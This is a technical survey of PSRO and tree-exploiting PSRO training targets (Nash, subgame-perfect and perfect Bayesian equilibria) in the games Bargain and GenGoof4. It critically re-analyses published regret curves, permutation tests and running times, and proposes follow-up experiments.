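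Suppose the target is "stay out, fight". Player 2's learner plays thousands of games in which player 1 always stays out of the market. The learner's reward never depends on what it does after entry, so its behavior there comes from the network's random starting weights and whatever it learned elsewhere. TE-PSRO may still add this network at the information set after entry, because the softmax rule sometimes selects information sets that the target never reaches. Player 1's learner tries entering, but it learns to stay out because player 2 always fights.

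When the learners train against "enter, share", player 2's learner faces the decision after entry in every game, and player 1's learner sees how a sensible opponent replies to entry. This is the most plausible way for SPE targets to improve the data. When a learner leaves the expected path, its opponents respond as well as the model allows instead of carrying out a threat that would lower their own payoff.

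SPE targets still leave the gap in coverage. In the longer version of the entry game, player 1 chooses whether to resist or retreat after a fight. Under the SPE, player 2 never fights, so player 1's learner never trains on that decision.

The gap widens when the players share training data. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, collect one batch of games in which every player follows the target, then train all the new policies on it. This saves simulation, but the data now lack even the learner's own experiments. They tried three remedies:

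- The learner keeps to its old strategy wherever the batch has too little data.
- The players deviate from the target at random while generating the batch.
- The program goes back to separate training for each player in some rounds.

In Leduc poker, deliberate deviations aimed at particular parts of the game gave the best balance between accuracy and the number of games. Occasional separate training came close to the accuracy of standard PSRO. The deviations, like the small mistakes in Selten's perfect equilibrium, give some probability to positions that would otherwise go unreached.

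The problem also arises outside PSRO. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) studies how an outsider can learn players' payoffs by watching them play and offering payments. After each game, the outsider has seen only the actions the players took, not what they would have done elsewhere in the game. Its method pays players to behave in a prescribed way at decisions other than the one under study.

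### Other remedies for overfitting to an equilibrium

Researchers looked for better targets than an exact Nash equilibrium long before they tried SPE. Bighashdel and colleagues describe two kinds of overfitting. New strategies may be good only against an equilibrium of a small, unrepresentative model. In games with several equilibria, a run may also explore around one of them and miss the rest. An SPE solver changes which equilibrium the run trains against, while most of the alternatives move the target away from exact equilibrium.

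Fictitious play differs most from training against a Nash equilibrium, because it uses an equal mixture of strategies regardless of their payoffs. Other solvers mix a Nash equilibrium with the equal mixture or with earlier targets. Projected replicator dynamics gives every strategy a minimum probability, so it also trains the learner against strategies outside the equilibrium.

Such a minimum also rules out the empty threat in the entry game. If each strategy must have a probability of at least 0.01, player 1 enters at least 1% of the time, so fighting lowers player 2's payoff. Player 2 then does best to share 99% of the time. Player 1 earns 2.97 on average by entering and 2 by staying out, so the threat no longer deters entry. A solver can therefore avoid some non-credible threats without using any information about subgames. This only works at positions that at least one strategy in the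 model reaches.

Wang and Wellman's solver, regularized replicator dynamics, starts from the equal mixture and shifts probability toward strategies that earn more than the current average until regret in the empirical game reaches a set threshold. The earlier game, whose empirical equilibrium had a regret of 10 in the true game, shows why stopping early can help. If both players use strategy 2 with probability $p$ and strategy 1 otherwise, the regret is $2(1-p)$ in the empirical game and $4+6p$ in the true game.

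| Threshold | Where the solver stops | Regret in the empirical game | Regret in the true game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $p = 0.5$ | 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | $p = 0.75$ | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | $p = 1$ | 0 | 10 |

A looser threshold gives a better target here, but it weakens the stopping argument, because the best response to an inexact equilibrium may already be in the model. In Wang and Wellman's method, the threshold can also shrink during the run, which brings later targets closer to exact equilibria.

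A different approach keeps the target but changes what the learner maximizes. Wang and Wellman (2024) motivate this with the traveler's dilemma, in which each player names a number from 1 to 5. If the numbers match, each receives that number plus 1. Otherwise both receive the lower number plus 1, but the player who named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less.

Starting from 5, double oracle undercuts by one in each round until both players name 1, which is the only equilibrium. The players' total payoff falls from 12 to 4. Regret is 2 in each of the first four rounds and drops to 0 in the fifth, so the regret curve shows no progress until the run is finished.

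Now suppose the learner maximizes the average of both players' payoffs. Against 5, naming 5 gives an average of 6 and naming 4 gives an average of 5, so the learner adds no new strategy. The run stops at a profile that pays each player 6 but has a regret of 2. With a changed objective, a run stopping is therefore no longer evidence of equilibrium. If the learner puts more than 3/4 of the weight on its own payoff, it undercuts again. In Wang and Wellman's bargaining experiments, a weight of 0.8 on the learner's own payoff led to a higher total payoff than equal weights did.

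### Regret can rise between epochs

Regret can rise during a run even when the run is certain to reach zero regret eventually. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Strategy 2 beats strategy 1 by 1 point, strategy 3 beats strategy 2 by 2 points, and strategies 1 and 3 tie. Double oracle starts with strategy 1, where each player could gain 1 by switching to strategy 2, so the regret is 2. It then adds strategy 2, and the new equilibrium uses only that strategy. Each player could now gain 2 by switching to strategy 3, so the regret rises to 4.

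This game has a single simultaneous move, so a subgame-perfect solver would return the same equilibria and produce the same increase. McAleer and colleagues show that the increase can be arbitrarily large in other games of this type.

Anytime double oracle solves a separate game for each player. In that game, the player is limited to the strategies found so far, but the opponent may use any strategy in the true game. In the example, the solution plays strategy 1 with probability 2/3 and strategy 2 with probability 1/3. An opponent can earn 2/3 with either strategy 2 or strategy 3, so the regret is 4/3. The regret of these solutions never rises from one round to the next, and when the method stops, it has found an equilibrium of the true game.

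In large games, an approximate version adjusts the mixture while a reinforcement learner keeps training to beat it. If the learner's responses are exact and the regret within each separate game is at most $\varepsilon$, the measured regret can rise by at most $2\varepsilon$ per round. The method uses the same number of training games as ordinary PSRO.

The targets here are the minimum-regret profiles described earlier, whose regret cannot rise whatever the training target, so a curve that never rises is not in itself a sign of better strategies. In practice, a run can stop at any time without returning a worse profile than it had before. McAleer and colleagues' guarantees apply to two-player zero-sum games, not to bargaining.

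Their method can also be slow. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with many moves, the equilibrium plays every move equally often, so a method that adds one deterministic strategy at a time has to add every move. McAleer and colleagues therefore also add a randomized strategy in each round, trained against the opponent's current best response. This often reached low regret in far fewer rounds.

### New solvers from 2025 and 2026

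Much recent work looks for better solvers without using the game tree. Li and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to find a complicated solver, then reduced it to its essential parts. The simpler version uses CFR's rule, except that it adds to each strategy's running total the strategy's expected payoff minus the unweighted average payoff of all the strategies found so far. The number of steps grows with the number of strategies.

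Both solvers ranked among the top three in all 18 test games. On games not used in the search, the simpler one had about 13% lower exploitability than the original, averaged on a logarithmic scale. Neither has a proof of convergence, so the stopping argument may not apply to them. Li and colleagues ran a single search and used exact best responses, so it is unclear how the solvers would perform with learned responses.

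*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) changes how a new strategy enters the mixture. Some solvers update the mixture continually, multiplying each strategy's weight by a factor that depends on its latest payoff. When a new strategy arrives, an earlier solver of this kind resets all the weights to equal values, discarding what it has learned.

The new method gives a new strategy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. This takes only one payoff calculation, against the opponent's average play so far. If two existing strategies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets a weight of 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, whereas a reset would give each strategy 1/3. Using the full history can concentrate the mixture too much, and a version that discounts the history often did better in experiments.

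In each round, Zhang and colleagues train responses to targets from several solvers and, for each response, estimate how low the regret could go if they added it to the set. They keep the response with the lowest estimate, along with a best response to the best mixture it makes possible. In principle, an SPE could be one of the targets, though the method is limited to two-player zero-sum games.

*Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver (GEMS)* (2025) addresses the computing resources needed for large strategy sets. It replaces the growing collection of separate policies with a single generator network and avoids filling in the full payoff table.

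## Experiments comparing Nash with refined equilibria as training targets

No theorem settles whether refined or plain Nash targets bring regret to zero faster, so the evidence comes from experiments. In 2025, Konicki and colleagues ran TE-PSRO with SPE targets and with Nash targets and compared the regret curves. In 2026, Konicki and colleagues repeated the comparison with PBE targets in place of SPE targets. Both studies used the games Bargain and GenGoof4, which differ in what information is hidden from the players.

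### Bargain

In Bargain, two players have up to five rounds to divide a pool of five to seven items, which come in up to three types. Each player privately knows how much it values each type. The whole pool is always worth 10 to each player, and at least one type has value for both.

Each player has a private outside offer, also a bundle of items, that it receives if the talks fail. The simulator labels the offer low if it is worth 5 or less to the player, and high otherwise. A player may disclose this label with each proposal but can't lie about it.

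Player 1 moves first in every round. On its turn, a player can accept the other's latest proposal, walk away or make a new proposal, except that player 1 must make a proposal on its first turn. Payoffs shrink by 1% per round, so a deal in round $\rho$ gives a player $0.99^{\rho-1}$ times the value of its share, and a failure in round $\rho$ gives $0.99^{\rho}$ times the value of its outside offer.

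These rules allow many empty threats. Suppose player 2 has an outside offer worth 4 and plans to refuse any share worth less than 8. On the last turn of round 5, accepting a share worth 6 would give player 2 $0.99^4 \times 6 = 5.76$, while refusing would give it $0.99^5 \times 4 = 3.80$, so it would accept if play got that far. But if player 1 responds to the threat by offering 8 in round 1, play never reaches that turn, and the plan to refuse can be part of a Nash equilibrium.

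An SPE excludes this plan only if the decision lies in a proper subgame of the empirical tree, and such subgames start only after both players have disclosed their labels. If player 1 discloses its label on its first turn, player 2 can tell all four combinations of labels apart. If player 1 does not disclose it, player 2 knows only its own label, so the four positions form two information sets of two.

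Konicki and colleagues list the five pools they drew at random for their 2026 experiments. The number of moves in the table below is twice the number of divisions plus two, because a player can propose each division with or without disclosure, accept, or walk away.

| Items of each type | Possible divisions | Moves per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 2, 0, 3 | 12 | 26 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 18 | 38 |
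| 3, 1, 2 | 24 | 50 |
| 1, 4, 2 | 30 | 62 |

The smallest pool gives a much simpler game than the others. It contains five identical items worth 10 in total to each player, so each item is worth 2 to both. The players therefore have no private item values and cannot gain by trading one type of item for another, which leaves only the outside offers uncertain.

### GenGoof4

GenGoof4 is an abstract version of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid on a series of prize cards. GenGoof4 lasts three rounds. Each round starts with a chance event that both players see. Player 1 then picks one of four actions, and player 2 picks one of four without seeing player 1's choice. At the end of the round, both players know everything that has happened.

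The event has four possible outcomes in the first round. An outcome cannot recur, so three remain for the second round and two for the third. For each combination of outcome and actions, the designers drew a random reward between 0 and 10 for each player. A player's payoff is the sum of its three rewards, so it is at most 30.

The full game has $4 \times 16 \times 3 \times 16 \times 2 \times 16 = 98{,}304$ endings and 6,340 information sets per player. It is far smaller than the games with billions of positions for which Rudolph and colleagues compute exact best responses.

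In GenGoof4, each round's rewards depend only on that round's event and actions, and the players' earlier actions don't affect later events. If the players play an equilibrium of each round's four-by-four game regardless of what happened before, the result is an SPE of the whole game. A Nash equilibrium can include worse play in later rounds, as long as it follows actions that nobody takes. For example, player 2 could threaten to lower player 1's reward in round 3 unless player 1 chooses a certain action in round 1.

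### How the 2025 runs worked

For Bargain, Konicki and colleagues trained against Nash equilibria in some runs and SPEs in others. Within each group, they scored a Nash equilibrium of the empirical game in some runs and an SPE in others. They did this for five values of the growth parameter $M$ (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16), which limits how many of a player's information sets gain a new network in each epoch. Each of the 20 combinations had 25 runs, for a total of 500.

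Every comparison between targets under the same evaluation solver satisfies the consistency rule. However, separate runs were scored with a Nash equilibrium and with an SPE, so a difference between the two sets of scores reflects different runs as well as different solvers. Both scores are ordinary regret from the start of the game, so an SPE score does not show how a player would do if play started partway through the true game.

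Each run began with a tree that covered only the players' first turns and held one untrained network per player. It lasted at most 30 epochs and could end sooner under the 0.1 stopping rule described earlier. Each epoch simulated 100 games for Bargain and 200 for GenGoof4.

The best responses came from a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each available action. It was small, with one hidden layer of 100 units. For the pool with one item of the first type and two of each other type, it took 106 inputs and chose among 38 moves.

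Each player's network trained for 150,000 steps. At first it chose every move at random, and the share of random moves fell steadily to 2%. Konicki and colleagues picked these settings in a random search whose options included larger networks and up to a million steps.

The network's inputs include the player's own high or low label but not the exact value of its outside offer, so the network cannot distinguish an offer worth 1 from one worth 5. That difference should determine which shares the player accepts near the end. If the players know their exact offers, as the game's rules suggest, the network cannot learn some profitable deviations, however long it trains.

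### Results with SPE targets

At every setting in Bargain, TE-PSRO reached lower regret than PSRO with a payoff table. Those settings include Nash targets, so the benefit of the tree does not depend on using a refined equilibrium as the target.

The choice of target had a less consistent effect. At $M=4$ and $M=8$, average regret approached zero faster with SPE targets than with Nash targets under both evaluation solvers. At the other values of $M$, neither target led throughout.

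For GenGoof4, Konicki and colleagues also varied how many rounds of chance events the empirical tree could include. SPE targets did better than Nash targets when the tree included chance events from only the first round or the first two rounds. Both targets also had their lowest regret in these settings. They report no such lead for SPE when the tree included the events from all three rounds. They ran five trials per setting for this game and did no significance tests.

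The GenGoof4 trees were larger than the Bargain trees, but their size varied much less from run to run. Konicki and colleagues attribute this to the length of the games. Each player moves only three times in GenGoof4, so the tree soon covers whole games. In Bargain each player can move up to five times, and the length of the tree's paths depends on where it grows. This is one reason to expect noisier comparisons in Bargain.

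### The permutation tests

Konicki and colleagues tested the Bargain results by measuring the area under each regret curve from epoch 5 onward, leaving out the noisy start. A smaller area means regret fell sooner or further. They subtracted the SPE area from the Nash area, so a positive difference favors SPE. They then randomly reassigned the Nash and SPE labels to the runs 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of these shuffles in which the difference exceeded the real one.

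The table gives all ten tests. The last two columns show how long the slowest run took for each target, in hours.

| $M$ | Evaluation solver | Nash area minus SPE area | p-value | Slowest run, Nash target | Slowest run, SPE target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nash | −0.587 | 0.862 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | SPE | 0.210 | 0.286 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | Nash | −0.152 | 0.600 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | SPE | −0.453 | 0.823 | 14 | 18 |
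| 4 | Nash | 0.124 | 0.007 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | SPE | 0.787 | 0.105 | 12 | 7 |
| 8 | Nash | 0.908 | 0.006 | 19 | 6 |
| 8 | SPE | 0.938 | 0.021 | 17 | 8 |
| 16 | Nash | −0.209 | 0.636 | 31 | 30 |
| 16 | SPE | 0.488 | 0.086 | 38 | 8 |

Three of the ten p-values are below 0.05, all at $M=4$ or $M=8$. In four of the ten tests the SPE runs had the larger area, so they did worse. In the main text of the conference version, Konicki and colleagues give only the three small p-values and describe the results at other values of $M$ as less consistent and less significant.

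Konicki and colleagues did not correct for running ten tests, which makes a small p-value more likely to appear by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005, and none of the ten p-values is that low. The smallest is 0.006, but with only 1,000 shuffles it is uncertain by about 0.002 either way, so more shuffles could put it above or below 0.005.

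Bonferroni is a strict standard. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results called significant, would keep the two smallest p-values at the 5% level. Fisher's method combines all ten tests into one p-value of about 0.002, assuming the tests are independent, so these results would be surprising if SPE targets never helped at any setting. The evidence that SPE targets help at some setting is stronger than the evidence that they help at any particular $M$.

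The entry for $M=4$ with Nash scoring looks wrong because its difference is only 0.124, yet its p-value is among the smallest. If the shuffled differences are roughly normal, each row's difference and p-value imply a standard deviation, which is between 0.36 and 0.63 in the other nine rows but only 0.05 in this one. The runs may have been unusually alike at this setting, or the difference may be a misprint for 1.24, which would imply a standard deviation of 0.50. Without this row, Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.02 instead of 0.002.

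The differences are also small. If the area is a plain sum of regret over epochs 5 to 30, the largest difference, 0.938, is an average gap of about 0.04 per epoch in a game where the pool is worth 10 to each player. The gap was probably wider in the middle of the runs, since both curves end near zero. For instance, a gap of 0.3 lasting three epochs would give an area of 0.9. This modest head start may still be useful when each epoch takes hours.

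The choice of $M$ may also have favored SPE. Konicki and colleagues found that 4 and 8 were the best values by comparing runs that used SPE targets. Nash targets may do best at some other value, so a fair comparison would use the best $M$ for each target. It would also use separate runs for choosing $M$ and for comparing the targets, as Rudolph and colleagues did when they tuned their algorithms.

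The 25 runs per setting cover only five versions of Bargain, with five random seeds each, so a large benefit in one version could produce the average lead. Separate results for each version would show whether the benefit holds in all five, including any as simple as the pool of identical items.

### What the regret curves measure

Konicki and colleagues do not say how they found the best responses they used to compute regret in the true game. The only method they describe for finding best responses is a deep Q-network. If they used it here too, every point on the curves is a lower bound on the true regret.

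This matters most near zero, where the curves end. In Naboulsi's auctions, a learned exploiter found nearly all of a large regret but half or less of a very small one. A Bargain curve that settles near zero therefore shows that this small network found little left to gain, but a larger network or one that sees the exact outside offer might find more.

The stopping rule also makes the regret measurement circular. A run stops when the network gains no more than 0.1 against the current solution, so if the same kind of network is then used to measure that solution's regret, the result is almost guaranteed to be low. A run in which training failed would look the same as one that had reached equilibrium.

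An error of this kind would not bias the comparison if equally large for both targets, but nobody has checked that it is. SPE targets could lead to strategies that are harder for a small network to exploit without being closer to equilibrium. The error could also favor Nash targets, if opponents that respond sensibly everywhere make profitable deviations easier to learn. GenGoof4 is small enough that exact calculation would settle this.

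### Running times

The times in the table suggest that SPE targets also reduced computing time. The slowest SPE run took less time than the slowest Nash run in seven of the ten comparisons, more in two, and the same in one. At $M=8$ with Nash scoring, the slowest SPE run took 6 hours and the slowest Nash run took 19.

These figures are maximums, so each comes from a single run and doesn't show how long a typical run took. At $M=16$ with SPE scoring, the slowest Nash run took 38 hours and the slowest SPE run took 8, but the other 24 runs for each target may have taken similar times.

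A run could be short because ComputeSPE is faster than the ordinary CFR solver, because the trees stayed smaller, or because the run stopped after fewer epochs. Stopping early is good if the solution is near equilibrium, but it may only mean that the learner failed to find an improvement. Median times and the number of epochs each run completed would distinguish these cases.

### Results with PBE targets

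The 2026 study kept the TE-PSRO framework but replaced SPE with PBE, which also constrains play at information sets where no subgame starts. Konicki and colleagues computed PBE targets with PBE-CFR and Nash targets with ordinary CFR, using 500 iterations for each. They scored every run by the true-game regret of a Nash equilibrium of its empirical game. The comparison therefore follows the consistency rule, but they did not use a second evaluation solver to check whether the ranking holds.

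| | Bargain | GenGoof4 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | 25 | 5 |
| Values of $M$ | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Chance events allowed in the tree | Not varied | First round, first two, or all three |
| Result | No clear winner | PBE mostly ahead |

In Bargain, the two regret curves stayed close together as they fell to approximately zero. Nash targets did slightly better at $M=4$ and PBE targets slightly better at $M=8$. In GenGoof4, PBE targets did better in most comparisons between runs with the same chance events in the tree.

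Konicki and colleagues report no significance tests for either game. With five runs per target in GenGoof4, a permutation test could produce a p-value as low as 1 in 252, but only if every PBE run beat every Nash run. A lead on average but not in every run would be much weaker evidence. The lead appeared under several settings, which strengthens the evidence, but the published curves do not show in how many of them it would pass a test.

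Konicki and colleagues suggest that the games' information structure explains the difference. In GenGoof4, player 1's current move is always hidden from player 2. As the tree grows, more of player 2's information sets contain several positions, so a solver that gives player 2 beliefs about those positions should be more useful. In Bargain's empirical trees, only the outside-offer labels are hidden, and only until both players disclose them. Large parts of these trees therefore have information sets with a single position, where beliefs add nothing.

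### Why the two studies do not fit together

This explanation does not account for the 2025 result. Where every information set contains a single position, SPE and PBE both require only that each player choose an optimal action at every position. If large parts of the Bargain trees are like this, the two targets should be nearly the same in those parts. Yet SPE targets beat Nash targets in Bargain at $M=4$ and $M=8$, and PBE targets did not clearly beat them at either value.

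Refinement can matter even when every information set contains a single position. Subgame perfection is most demanding in such games, because a subgame can start at every position. The earlier entry game is one of them, and refinement changes its solution from "stay out, fight" to "enter, share".

The explanation also overstates the role of beliefs in GenGoof4. Each round after the first starts a new subgame, because both players know everything that happened before. Within that subgame, play reaches player 2's next information set whatever player 1 does. An SPE therefore already requires player 2 to respond optimally to player 1's actual probabilities, without a separate system of beliefs.

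PBE-CFR may even be less strict than SPE there. As in the earlier example of entry by land or sea, player 2 can treat two actions as equally likely after an unexpected first round, although player 1 would strongly favor one of them. In an SPE, player 2 would have to use the true odds. The lead of PBE targets in GenGoof4 more likely comes from what PBE shares with SPE, which is sensible play after unexpected moves. This would fit the 2025 results, in which SPE targets also led in GenGoof4 under two of the three treatments.

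The conflict is then limited to Bargain. In their 2026 paper, Konicki and colleagues cite their earlier SPE result but do not discuss the difference. What follows is conjecture, because no published experiment tests it.

The simplest possibility is that the SPE lead in Bargain arose by chance. It was small and depended on $M$, and a repeat with new random seeds might not reproduce it. It is also possible that the benefit was real but went undetected in 2026, because 25 runs per target are few for detecting an effect of that size.

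The solvers may differ in accuracy. ComputeSPE solves the game from the end backward, so it computes early decisions against later play that is already fixed. PBE-CFR learns all the decisions at once, so early decisions first adapt to later play that is still changing. A Bargain path can have ten turns, and 500 iterations may not be enough for good play at the end to influence the first proposal. Konicki and colleagues measured the accuracy of PBE-CFR only on PrivateGenGoof4 and PrivateGenGoof5, in which the players make six and eight moves in total.

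The solvers may also pick different equilibria. Bargaining games often have many equilibria that divide the gains differently, and a refinement excludes only some of them. ComputeSPE and PBE-CFR could each return a valid refined equilibrium, with player 1 getting most of the pool in one and player 2 getting most of it in the other. The responses trained against them would then differ, even though neither equilibrium relies on empty threats. In that case, the 2025 lead would come from the equilibrium the solver happened to select, not from subgame perfection itself.

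Hidden information early in the game could also matter. No proper subgame exists until both players disclose their labels, so an SPE solver works like a plain Nash solver in that part of the game. PBE-CFR assigns beliefs there, including the equal division that can give player 2 the wrong odds. If most Bargain play stays in this part of the game, these beliefs could make PBE targets worse than SPE targets.

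The dependence on $M$ has a possible explanation. At $M=1$ or $2$, many later information sets hold only one network, so the solver has no choice there and the refined and plain equilibria coincide. At $M=16$, the fixed simulation budget leaves few games for each path, so a solver that works back from the end may pick actions that only looked good in a few lucky simulations. Refinement would then help most at values of $M$ in between. The permutation results fit this pattern, but at several settings they are noisy enough to be consistent with chance.

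### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The test that takes the least compute needs no new training. Researchers could solve the empirical trees from existing runs with all three solvers and compare the targets. If the SPE and PBE targets for the Bargain trees are nearly the same, a gap between their training results would point to chance or to differences between the two studies. If the targets differ, the regret of each one at every subgame would show whether PBE-CFR had made errors, and running the algorithm for 5,000 or 50,000 iterations would show whether more computation removes them. If both targets are accurate but still differ, the solvers have found different equilibria.

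The main test would train against all three targets in a single study, which neither paper did. It would use the same versions of the game and the same starting networks for every target, and choose $M$ separately for each target on runs excluded from the final comparison. One evaluation solver, or the best of several, would score all the runs.

The study would need more runs than before. Judging from the published p-values, chance alone typically shifts the difference in area by about 0.5 with 25 runs per target. If the true difference is 0.9, an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 50 runs per target for a single test planned in advance, or about 90 with a correction for ten tests.

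PrivateGenGoof4 is the natural game to add because SPE and PBE differ in it. Konicki and colleagues used it to check the accuracy of PBE-CFR but not to compare training targets. If player 1 makes an unexpected move, player 2 sees the move but not the chance event, so player 2's information set contains one position for each possible event. No subgame starts there, so SPE does not constrain player 2's reply, but PBE does.

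If refinement helps because it gives sensible play at unexpected positions, both refinements should beat Nash targets in GenGoof4, and PBE should have an extra advantage over SPE in PrivateGenGoof4. If refinement does not help, the three targets should perform alike in every game once there are enough runs. PBE-CFR may need a change before this test is fair. After an unexpected move, it would treat the four events as equally likely, even if their probabilities were 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, which player 1's move cannot affect. Applying Bayes' rule again from the last unexpected move would correct this.

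Exact regret would remove the doubts about the learned exploiter. It is easy to compute in both GenGoof games, but the five-round Bargain is too large. The pool with 38 moves per turn allows 36 proposals on each of ten turns, or about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ sequences of proposals. A two-round version has about 1.7 million, which is manageable even after multiplying by the possible values and outside offers. Researchers could use the smaller game to measure how much regret the deep Q-network misses for each training target, and take that into account when judging the curves from the full game.

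Experiments on the five large games for which Rudolph and colleagues released exact calculations would test whether the results extend beyond bargaining and Goofspiel. These are two-player zero-sum games, so CFR is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium, which would remove doubt about the solver's accuracy. Liar's dice would also serve as a control, because the dice stay hidden until the end. The game therefore has no proper subgame, and every Nash equilibrium is also an SPE. If the empirical tree keeps the dice hidden too, any difference between SPE and Nash targets would have to come from the solvers or from chance.
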